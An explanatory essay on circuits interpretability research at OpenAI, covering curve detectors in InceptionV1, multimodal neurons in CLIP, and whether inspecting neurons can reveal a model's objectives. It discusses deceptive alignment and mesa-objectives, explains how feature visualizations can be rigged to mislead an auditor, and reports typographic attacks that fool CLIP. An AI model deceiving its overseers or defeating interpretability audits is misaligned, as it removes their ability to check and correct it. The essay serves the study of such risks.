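# The OpenAI Clarity team's circuits analysis, and what it can and cannot reveal about a model's objectives

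## The circuits programme and what counts as a model's objective

Circuits analysis is a method for finding out how a trained neural network works. A researcher identifies what individual neurons respond to, then reads the numerical connections between them as the steps of an algorithm, much as a programmer might recover a program's source code from its machine code. Chris Olah and the Clarity team he led at OpenAI developed the method between roughly 2018 and 2021 on a network that classifies photographs.

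Safety was part of the motive for the circuits work. Training adjusts a network until it produces good outputs on a set of examples, but very different internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs on those examples. A developer who has seen only the outputs does not know which mechanism produced them, and the difference may show up only after release. If she could read the mechanism directly, she could check what the network had learned early enough to retrain it from the start. How far this extends to a network's goals, if it has any, is less clear and depends partly on what "goal" means.

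### The Clarity team and its journal

The work began in 2018, when Olah first tried to explain what a neuron does from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each earlier neuron affects it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes who did what after that. Gabriel Goh extended the work and found the first recurring pattern of connections. Nick Cammarata traced much larger circuits and studied the neurons that detect curves in detail, while Ludwig Schubert analysed a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Michael Petrov, Shan Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built software for the project. These six, all from OpenAI, signed the essay. Olah wrote most of the text and credited the thinking of the whole Clarity team. Chelsea Voss and others joined them on later articles.

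*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal that Olah had helped to found. It was the first article in the Circuits thread, a series to which the team and outside collaborators added eight more. Three of these examined one family of neurons or the circuit behind it. The others covered broader topics, including a catalogue of all the neurons in the classifier's first five layers and techniques for visualizing weights. On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year pause that might become permanent. The volunteer editors were worn out, and they no longer believed the idea behind the journal, that a proper academic venue would get institutions to take explanations and interactive articles seriously.

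By then Olah had left OpenAI. The company's announcement of 29 December (OpenAI, 2020) named only Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, and mentioned "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" who were going with him. Commenters in the discussion thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* added that Olah had announced his own departure on Twitter. According to a podcast interview the next year, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (Wiblin and Olah, 2021), Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020 and then helped to start Anthropic. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the founders made this research central to the company and turned it from images to language, working out the basic mathematics and software in 2021. Olah was still leading it in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse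 circuits* (2025) describes that company's later interpretability work on language models with deliberately few connections.

### Neurons, weights and rewards

A neural network of the kind the Clarity team studied is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. It multiplies every incoming activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. That last operation has the name ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". In symbols, with incoming activations a₁, a₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant b:

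activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 0.8 and −0.5, and a constant of zero. Incoming activations of 2 and 1 give 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. Incoming activations of 1 and 2 give 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. An input with a positive weight excites the neuron, and an input with a negative weight inhibits it.

Image networks add the complication of convolution. The weights between an earlier and a later neuron form a small grid, say five by five, and the network applies the same grid at every position in the image. This literature therefore uses "neuron" to mean one detector applied across the whole image, with an activation at each position. The grid also makes the weights easier to interpret, because a positive weight in its lower half means the later neuron responds more when the earlier one is active lower down.

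InceptionV1, the network the Clarity team studied most, is a network of this type that Google researchers built in 2014. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a determined group to inspect one at a time. Its training data came from ImageNet, more than a million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, including over a hundred breeds of dog. During training, an algorithm compared the network's guesses with the correct labels, calculated a measure of error called the loss, and adjusted every weight slightly in the direction that reduced it. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the network to learn how it works.

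Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with rewards. An agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and chooses an action, which affects what it observes next; now and then the environment pays out a number, the reward. The part of the agent that chooses is the policy, a function from observations to probabilities over the available actions. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come:

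V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the present situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In a common design, the policy and the value function share most of one network and separate only at the last layer. During training, the algorithm compares how an action turns out with the value estimate, and if the action did better than estimated, it makes the policy more likely to repeat it. After training, the policy can act without using the estimate. What an agent's value function rates highly and what its policy steers towards are therefore separate questions, even when both depend on the same neurons.

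### Three speculative claims

Most earlier work on interpretability looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed starting from individual neurons and weights, and spending thousands of hours on them if necessary. They based the proposal on three claims, which they called "speculative".

The Clarity team claims that features are the fundamental units of a network and that people can rigorously study and understand them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. Often a single neuron represents the feature, but sometimes a direction does, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. Many researchers doubted that such features were as common or as meaningful as this claim implies. Some held that image classifiers respond mainly to texture, or to patterns that no person would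 notice, and that supposed object detectors were misread texture detectors.

The Clarity team claimed that circuits can be understood as rigorously as features. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them, and most of the circuits the team had examined contained fewer than a dozen features. The team also claimed universality, meaning that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks, but acknowledged having only anecdotal evidence for it. They thought the programme could continue if universality proved false, but its purpose would change. Researchers would have to start again with each new model and would do best to concentrate on the few models that matter most to society.

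The Clarity team made strong claims on limited evidence, citing Theodor Schwann as a precedent. In 1839 Schwann made three claims about cells. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. A bold claim at least gives people something to test. Claims about circuits are also testable in a way that sweeping statements about a network are not, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The team acknowledged that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the model's behaviour, but hoped that, with enough effort, statements about behaviour could be broken down into statements about circuits. A claim about what a model is trying to achieve is about as broad as a statement about its behaviour can be, so it depends on that hope more than a claim about curve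 detectors does.

### What Olah hoped to gain

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, discussed these hopes with Olah at length and published his understanding of them in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on 1 November 2019. The post lists four uses for interpretability in Olah's order of importance. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Olah called the post "pretty accurate" and added that many of the ideas came from colleagues, not all of whom shared his views on safety.

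Auditing came first on the list. Before releasing a system, its developers would use every available tool to see what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended task, they would discard it and train another. Olah compared this to a mulligan, the free second shot that golfers sometimes allow each other. To measure progress, the team played an auditing game in which one researcher tampers with a network and another tries to find the change by examining its internals. According to the post, auditing helps as long as the system is not actively trying to deceive the tools. In the 2021 interview, Olah also described what he would settle for if complete understanding proved impossible. Researchers might understand one part of a model well enough to tell whether it was being manipulative, or, failing that, catch problems with some probability and so give society a sense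 of how common they are. Only the most ambitious version of this work would let researchers conclude that nothing is wrong.

Olah also thought that understanding models could make their design more deliberate. Machine-learning researchers mostly try things and keep what scores well, but engineers who understood why their models worked could plan the next one and foresee how it would fail. He also expected attitudes to change. Someone who has only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger pile, but after seeing one proper structural analysis, they would be alarmed by a bridge that lacked one. Better understanding could also lead to more powerful systems sooner, which Olah accepted, betting that the benefits would outweigh this risk. He was not convinced that understanding would improve performance more than trial and error. In the comments, he recalled that his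 group had studied InceptionV1 and worked out where a few extra neurons might improve how it handled curved surfaces, while other people had added layers more or less at random and got much better results.

Interpretability could also let people give feedback on a model's process as well as its answers, much as a teacher marks the working in a maths exercise. The training signal would then penalise a right answer that the model reached for a bad reason. Olah and his co-authors had already recognised the danger that rewarding a model for looking good under interpretability tools may teach it only to look good under them. An auditor who later relied on the same tools would then be worse off than before.

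The last use was what Cammarata had named "microscope AI". Researchers would train a model only to predict data, rather than build an agent that acts in the world, then examine the model's internals to find out what it had learned. People would still make the decisions. Hubinger's example is Google Translate, where a microscope would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge inside the model, not just its translations. Olah liked the idea very much but generally agreed that such systems would probably lose out to agents. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later in the same comments, offered some early evidence from Go, where programs had become far stronger than people. He observed that players had learned a good deal from watching the programs' moves but, to his knowledge, nothing from looking at their internals.

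All four uses assume that a very thorough understanding is possible. Olah pictured it as reverse compilation, the conversion of a network into code that a person can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. When a commenter asked what "faithful" meant, Goh noted that he could not speak for Olah but offered a working definition: the readable version could replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. Even code that met this demanding standard might not reveal a model's goals, because accuracy is measured on a particular set of inputs, and two programs can agree on all of those and behave differently on others. The circuits understood so far were also small. In 2021 Olah put the largest one his group had carefully understood at about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

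He sketched a curve of how interpretability changes as models get larger. The simplest models, such as a linear regression with a handful of coefficients, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are muddled because they lack the capacity to form the right concepts. Interpretability then improves as the concepts grow crisper, until the models reach roughly human level. After that the concepts stay crisp but become alien, and people need more and more effort to follow them. The evidence for the rising part of the curve was thin, and consisted mainly of the finding that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. Filan raised a difficulty that the curve does not address, which is that a system's concepts can be familiar to people and still be hard to find inside it. People understand one another's ideas, for example, but neuroscientists struggle to recover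 those ideas from the wiring of a brain.

### Three senses of "objective"

The word "objective" can refer to three different things, and an auditor who wants to know whether a model learned "the right thing" needs to know which of them to examine. The distinctions come largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

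The training objective is the reward or loss that the training algorithm optimizes. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base objective. The behavioural objective is the goal that best describes what the system does, including in situations unlike its training. They formally define it as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a procedure that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The internal objective is a goal represented inside the network that its computation uses to choose outputs. Hubinger and colleagues define a narrower version, the mesa-objective, which exists only where the network itself runs an optimization process, searching possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some criterion it represents.

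An agent in a simple platform game earns a reward of 1 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else, and in every training level the coin lies at the right-hand end. The game's code shows that the training objective is to reach the coin. But an agent that goes for the coin and an agent that goes for the right-hand end earn the same reward in all these levels, so neither the reward nor watching the agent in training can distinguish them. To find the behavioural objective, somebody has to move the coin and see where the agent goes. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red, which may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things.

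Suppose the agent in the altered levels runs to the right and ignores the coin. Researchers later named this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skill at the game but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. This behaviour does not reveal the internal objective. The network may represent the end of the level and the policy may steer by it, or the policy may be only a bundle of habits, such as pressing right and jumping at obstacles, with no represented goal. "Go right" would describe the behaviour equally well in both cases. Finding a feature that responds to coins would not settle the question either, because an agent represents many things it is not trying to reach, such as walls and enemies. A representation counts as an objective only if the agent uses it to choose actions aimed at reaching what it represents.

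Hubinger and colleagues insist that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. One can still assign the cap the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but doing so is uninformative. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger defended this definition over one that calls something an optimizer whenever it is useful to treat it as one. He argued that a mechanistic definition makes it possible to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer.

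The internal objective matters for safety because the reward no longer influences what the agent does once training ends. If the network searches for outputs that satisfy its own criterion, that criterion will govern its behaviour in new situations. The worst case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as though it shared the training objective while pursuing something else. Behavioural tests would be least informative in that case, which is the main argument for examining the network's internals. This argument presupposes that the network has a definite objective to find. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one, and that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent goals.

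### Why a classifier is a poor place to look for goals

InceptionV1 takes a picture and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories. It performs no actions, and its answer has no effect on the next picture it receives. Its training objective is low classification error. Its behavioural objective is, more or less, to label pictures the way it labels them, just as a bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues use image classifiers as their example of systems that training has optimized but that do not, in general, optimize anything themselves.

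They also offer a rough model of when a network would come to search for itself. Suppose that an environment contains N different kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Training has a total budget P of optimization power, measured in bits, where each bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. It can spend this budget on tuning fixed responses, which it must divide among all N situations, or on building a network that performs x bits of search for itself in whatever situation it meets. Building such a network costs f(x). The optimization that reaches each situation is then

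(P − f(x))/N + x

and training favours the x that makes this largest. If one more bit of search costs training fewer than N bits, it is worth having. As N grows, therefore, search becomes the better buy. The authors call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it predicts nothing about any particular network. It does suggest why an agent that must plan its way through endlessly varied surroundings is a likelier home for an internal objective than a classifier, for which a large stock of good visual detectors may be quite enough.

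A classifier can learn a mistaken concept, such as identifying an animal by its usual background, and an auditor would want to know. Finding a mistaken concept takes less than finding a goal. The auditor has to establish what a feature responds to and how it contributes to a label, but doesn't have to work out what the network would do to bring about an outcome. The Clarity team's early successes therefore tested the claims about features and circuits, but not whether the method can identify an aim.

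Olah knew of a more general form of this objection. In the 2019 comments, he listed the properties that critics said would defeat his approach, including reinforcement learning, planning, language and size, and he granted that the concern was reasonable. He also thought that reinforcement-learning agents could go wrong in many more ways than models trained only on data. But he remembered that in 2013 nobody expected this much progress on vision models, and many people thought that really understanding them was impossible. He was therefore wary of critics raising the standard each time the work advanced.

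## Finding out what a single neuron responds to

A weight between two neurons is hard to interpret without knowing what each neuron responds to, so the Clarity team began with single neurons. It studied ten far more closely than the rest. These ten are in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, and appear to detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose them for *Curve Detectors* partly to persuade sceptics, because most researchers accept that the first layer of an image network detects edges, and a curve is only a modest step beyond an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, which makes many experiments possible.

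Saying that a neuron detects curves can mean several things. It can mean that a strong activation reliably indicates a curve, or that the curve itself causes the activation, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. It can also mean that the neuron responds to curves of every colour and texture, or that it responds only to curves. A neuron could meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them, and the team's experiments test different ones.

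### Generating an image that excites the neuron

Feature visualization produces an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain the procedure. It starts from random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats the calculation on the new image. In symbols, with image x, activation a(x) and a small step size η, each step is

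x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The quantity a(x) can be the neuron's activation at one position in the image or, more often, its total over all positions. The same procedure works for a direction or the score of an output category.

Without further constraints, the image fills with noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the neuron strongly but resemble nothing in a photograph. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert do not fully understand why the patterns form, but part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the calculated pixel changes.

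The remedy is regularization, any constraint that pushes the image towards a more natural structure. One effective form is jitter, in which the program randomly shifts the image before each step, and perhaps rotates or rescales it too. This removes the effect of patterns that depend on the exact alignment of pixels, but preserves shapes such as curves. Blurring the image at each step also suppresses the noise, but it suppresses real edges too. Adding a model that has learned what photographs look like produces the most realistic pictures, but then nobody can be sure which of the two models a given detail came from.

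Everything in the image that differs from the initial noise is there because it raised the activation. The image therefore shows something that causes the neuron to respond, which photographs alone cannot do. But it shows only an extreme case, and possibly only one of several. For example, the image for unit 143 of mixed4a, a later layer, contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better description of what the neuron responds to. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron. However, because the penalty pushes the images to differ, it can also put unrelated objects into them.

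For the mixed3b neurons, the procedure produced curves every time, even with the penalty for similarity. The images also contained short lines at right angles to the curve, which the team called "combing" and could not explain. Perhaps many real curves, such as the rims of clocks and wheels, have lines running into them, or perhaps combing is a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

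### Photographs across the whole range of activation

A neuron might respond to curves when strongly active and to something else when weakly active, and feature visualization would miss this. Cammarata and colleagues checked for this by examining ImageNet photographs at every level of activation. Because some of the work was manual, they focused on one neuron, number 379. Its average value before ReLU is about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases.

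The photographs that excited neuron 379 most contained curves like the one in its visualization. Curves that were too flat or slightly off the preferred angle activated it more weakly. Activations around zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves turned by about 45 degrees. Curves turned further inhibited the neuron most. This gives a rough idea of how selective the neuron is, since its response falls from maximum to zero as a curve turns about 45 degrees from the preferred angle.

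To make the comparison less impressionistic, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle. The labels separated cleanly by activation. However, strong activations are so rare that they barely register in a plot of how often each level occurs, and most of the images in which the neuron fired at all excited it only weakly. The team therefore weighted each level of activation a by its size as well as its probability p(a), so that its contribution to the average output is

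a · p(a)

An activation of 10 that occurs a thousand times contributes as much to a neuron's output as an activation of 500 that occurs twenty times. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output.

That leaves 45% to explain, which is a lot if the neuron has only one function. Cammarata and colleagues explained it by labelling errors and by noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They had some evidence for the labelling errors. After labelling hundreds of images, Cammarata began to see afterimages of curves and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. The team then used attribution, which divides a neuron's activation among the earlier neurons that produced it. Before ReLU, each earlier neuron's share is its own activation multiplied by its weight. The team used feature visualization to turn these shares into pictures, which revealed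 faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as having none.

Attribution also helped test whether neuron 379 was a clock detector. Many of the photographs that excited it most were of clocks, but attribution traced the response to their curved rims. For the disputed 45%, however, attribution is weaker evidence than it seems, because the image it produces shows whatever the earlier neurons responded to, and many of those are themselves simple curve detectors. If they respond to curve-like noise, the image will show a curve whether or not the photograph contains one.

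### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

The team also drew its own curves, varying their orientation and radius, because photographs don't come with those measurements. Neuroscientists use drawn stimuli in the same way to test cells in the visual system. Some of the drawings raised neuron 379's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. The most effective ones matched the orientation and curvature of the neuron's visualization, but the neurons responded to a wide range of radii. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

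The team also drew angles to test whether the neurons would respond to any shape with the right orientation. Angles produced weaker activations, which grew as the corner became rounder. Straight edges within a narrow range of orientations also produced a partial response, which is reasonable if one thinks of a straight edge as a curve with an infinite radius.

Drawings can test only the alternatives that someone thinks to draw. They did reveal a weakness that the photographs had not, which is that barely perceptible changes in a drawn curve sometimes altered the activation by several standard deviations. A neuron can therefore be a curve detector for practical purposes and still be vulnerable to small changes in an image. Cammarata and colleagues expected that varying individual pixels would expose worse cases.

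In the remaining experiment, the team took photographs that excited one of the ten neurons, rotated the photographs, and recorded the activations of all ten. A neuron's tuning curve plots its activation against the angle of rotation. Each curve had a single rounded peak at the neuron's preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose. This is good evidence that the ten respond to rotated versions of the same thing. It also counts against explanations such as the clock detector, because there is no obvious reason why the responses of ten detectors of different objects should rise and fall in turn as the image rotates.

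The curve detector family does not cover every angle equally. Ten evenly spaced neurons would be 36 degrees apart, but the plot made with drawn curves had two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the other. The team pointed out that mixed3b also contains neurons that respond to curves at two different angles, which help fill the gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found more curve features at several of the missing orientations. These features were directions spread over many neurons. Gorton found them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Inspecting single neurons had therefore missed some curve features, even in the most closely studied family of neurons in InceptionV1.

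Curve detection has independent support in other networks. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes tests of AlexNet with simple closed shapes that the same research group had used to study neurons in V4, a visual area of the brain. A model of curvature selectivity developed for V4 fit some of AlexNet's units well, and those units responded to their preferred shape in different positions.

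### Unexpected features and expensive ones

Researchers who look for curves may find them because they expect to. The neurons described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) are a useful comparison because nobody had predicted them. The Clarity team found fifteen while cataloguing everything in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors. Each responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. In photographs, this pattern often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background, such as around the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neurons also fire away from the edges of objects, for example at the text of a watermark, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

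The team confirmed the description with artificial patterns, varying the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two levels of detail. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. Similar families of neurons appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network. Researchers can therefore use these methods to identify a feature that no one had in mind, at least when it is simple enough to reproduce with a few adjustable patterns.

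Few features are as simple as curves. Olah and colleagues describe a later neuron that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. Its visualization is an anatomically impossible dog, and the photographs that activate it also suggest that it detects dogs' heads. To test it as they tested the curve detectors, the team would need to render a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from many angles, and even that would cover only a few of the ways dogs differ. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that such tests take a lot of effort for abstract features, and they prefer to rely on the weights in those cases. If a network represents a goal, it will presumably be among the more abstract features, which take the most effort to test this way.

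The time spent studying each neuron also matters. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, which is far too slow for a whole network. They responded to this concern by saying that the extra months had added detail to an account they already had at first glance. That may be true of curves, but first impressions can be wrong. Unit 406 of mixed4a looks like a detector of upward curves that also responds at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles.

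Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, but acknowledged that they had studied many of them for only a few minutes. Automated labelling would save time, but it makes errors of its own. The researchers compared their categories with those of Net Dissect, a program that labels each neuron with the concept from a prepared set that correlates best with its activity. In the layer mixed3b, the program gave object labels to many neurons that looked like ordinary curve or boundary detectors. It labelled one neuron as a cat detector, though the neuron appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. A neuron's activity can correlate with a concept that the neuron does not detect, and the program could not choose a description missing from its set.

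### Whether the pictures help people predict anything

If a visualization explains a neuron, people who have seen it should be able to predict what the neuron will do. Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the reference images were feature visualizations and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. The visualizations were informative, but less so than the photographs, though the task may favour photographs because the images to be judged were photographs too.

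The supposed advantage of feature visualizations is that they isolate what causes a unit to activate. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by asking people which of two patches placed over a photograph would change a unit's activation more. People with no reference images were right about 60% of the time. Feature visualizations raised this to roughly two-thirds, and so did reference photographs. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine vision models and found none whose units people could predict better than InceptionV1's, although several were much newer and larger. This counts against Olah's hope that features would become crisper as models improved, at least for single units and this type of task.

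Visualizations can also be manipulated. They look unlike photographs, so a network can contain extra neurons that distinguish the two. Someone who controls the weights could use these to make another neuron's visualization show almost anything, while leaving that neuron's response to photographs unchanged. An auditor who relied only on visualizations would then describe the neuron wrongly. Also examining photographs across the neuron's whole range of activation would give the auditor a good chance of noticing the mismatch.

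The Clarity team never relied on visualizations alone. In their overview of early vision, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues compared a visualization to a variable name in a program, which reminds the reader what the variable is for without describing everything it does. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves. Four are the experiments with visualizations, photographs, drawings and rotation, and the other three depend on how the neurons connect to the rest of the network. For example, in *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set weights by hand to build artificial curve neurons, whose responses to drawn curves approximated those of the natural neurons.

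This is a good answer to objections that affect only one of the methods, because an error in the visualizations is unlikely to recur in hand-labelled photographs. It is weaker against the possibility of a rare exception. Olah and colleagues conceded that their arguments did not fully exclude a curve detector responding to some other stimulus, but showed only that such a stimulus must be uncommon or produce weaker activations. That hardly matters for a study of vision, but it would be more troubling to an auditor looking for behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

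### A failure found by inspecting neurons

The methods led the researchers to one failure that they could then demonstrate in a model's behaviour. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images from the internet with text. The researchers examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image-processing half and judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense separately, and 6% remained unexplained.

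Many of these neurons respond to an idea in any form. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider". This range makes the neurons harder to describe. The team labelled more than 400 images for a neuron associated with East Africa and found that its strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar national symbols. At medium strength, which is far more common, it responded mostly to people's apparent ethnicity. A researcher who had looked only at the images that activated the neuron most strongly would have given it an innocuous name and missed what it usually responds to.

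Because the neurons responded so strongly to written words, the team suspected that a word on an object might override the object itself. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read, and proposed attacking it this way after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. The researchers then looked for neurons that responded to both an object and suitable text. One responded to piggy banks and dollar signs, and another to waste containers and the word "trash".

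*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes attacks that used printed text to make a simple classifier, built on CLIP's features, misidentify objects in photographs. The team printed the text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, altering less than a tenth of the pixels. Without the text, the classifier identified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack succeeded if its target category became the most likely answer when it had not been before. The word "trash" produced the answer "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%.

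The team found other attacks without looking inside the model, by trying short category names one after another. One of these, "shark", succeeded in 62.2% of cases. This search could not have found "meow" or dollar signs, which came from inspecting neurons, because they are not category names. Inspection suggested where a weakness might lie, and the experiment with 1,000 photographs showed how serious it was.

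An inspection that finds nothing is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, mentions that CLIP could often recognize a photograph taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. The team looked for a San Francisco neuron but could not find one, and could not break the concept down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They believed the information was somewhere in the activations, in a form they had not identified.

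### From what a neuron detects to what it does

Some of CLIP's neurons respond to sensitive subjects, including one that responds to hate speech and sexual content. Goh and colleagues thought this neuron could be a warning sign of prejudice in the model, but they also pointed out that the model might use such a neuron to match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. The same images would excite the neuron in both cases, so the difference would be in the weights that lead out of it.

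InceptionV1 contains milder examples of the same gap. The experiments with artificial patterns showed that a high-low frequency detector distinguishes detail on the left from detail on the right. Yet many neurons in the next layer respond in much the same way whichever side the detail is on, and use the detector mainly as a sign of a boundary between objects. Some neurons in mixed3a respond to triangles, but later layers often seem to use them just to detect several edges at once. A correct description of what excites a neuron can thus include distinctions that the network does not use.

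A neuron that responds to something an agent seeks and one that responds to something it avoids could have equally clear visualizations and tuning curves. A mistake about how the agent uses a neuron could therefore reverse the conclusion about what the agent pursues.

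## Reading an algorithm from the weights

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah pointed out that researchers often examine the weights of a network's first layer but not those of later layers. First-layer weights connect to pixels, whose meaning is already known, but weights in later layers connect neurons whose meaning researchers must first work out.

### What counts as a circuit

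In formal terms, Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, with features as its nodes. Each node is either a neuron or a direction, and an edge joins two nodes only if they lie in adjacent layers. When both nodes are neurons, the edge carries the weight between them. When they are directions, the weight is

n₁ W n₂ᵀ

Here W is the matrix of weights between the two layers, with a row for each earlier neuron and a column for each later one. The list n₁ gives how much each earlier neuron contributes to the direction in the earlier layer, and n₂ does the same for the later layer. The raised T turns n₂ from a row into a column so that the multiplication yields a single number.

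Suppose that two earlier neurons connect to a later neuron A with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and to a later neuron B with weights of −0.2 and 0.2. A researcher who treats the earlier neurons as separate nodes draws edges from each to both A and B. If she instead treats their sum, the direction (1, 1), as one feature, the weight to A is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and the weight to B is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. The edge to B disappears, although the network has not changed. A circuit therefore depends on which features the researcher chooses as nodes, and a poor choice can hide a connection or suggest one that does not matter.

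A researcher diagramming a circuit also has to decide which connections to show. The Clarity team's guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1 shows each neuron with the earlier neurons to which it has the strongest weights, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). This keeps the diagrams readable, but a hundred weak connections left out of a diagram can together matter as much as one strong connection in it. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many of the smaller weights in the curve detectors.

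### Two convolutions in one diagram

Because InceptionV1 is convolutional, each edge carries a whole grid of weights. Many of its neurons, including the curve detectors, receive their input in two steps. A 1×1 convolution, which combines neurons at a single position without using neighbouring positions, first reduces the layer to a smaller set of neurons called a bottleneck. A 3×3 or 5×5 convolution then combines the bottleneck neurons across neighbouring positions. To show how an earlier neuron a affects a later neuron b, the team multiplied the two sets of weights together:

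K(a → b, position) = Σ U(a → c) · V(c → b, position)

U holds the weights of the 1×1 convolution, V holds those of the larger one, and the sum runs over the bottleneck neurons c. The result is one grid for each pair of neurons. Olah and colleagues found it useful to think of these grids as a single low-rank matrix. This means that for any given later neuron, every grid is a mixture of the same patterns, at most one for each bottleneck neuron.

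The multiplication ignores the ReLU between the two steps. Suppose neurons p and q feed one bottleneck neuron with weights of 1 and −1, and the bottleneck neuron feeds a later neuron with a weight of 2. Multiplied out, the weights from p and q are 2 and −2. If p is 3 and q is 1, the bottleneck neuron's activation is 2 and it contributes 4 to the later neuron, which matches the multiplied-out weights (6 − 2). If p is 1 and q is 3, the bottleneck total is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The later neuron then receives nothing, but the multiplied-out weights give 2 − 6 = −4. A diagram made this way can therefore show inhibition that does not occur on a particular image, because the bottleneck neuron is off.

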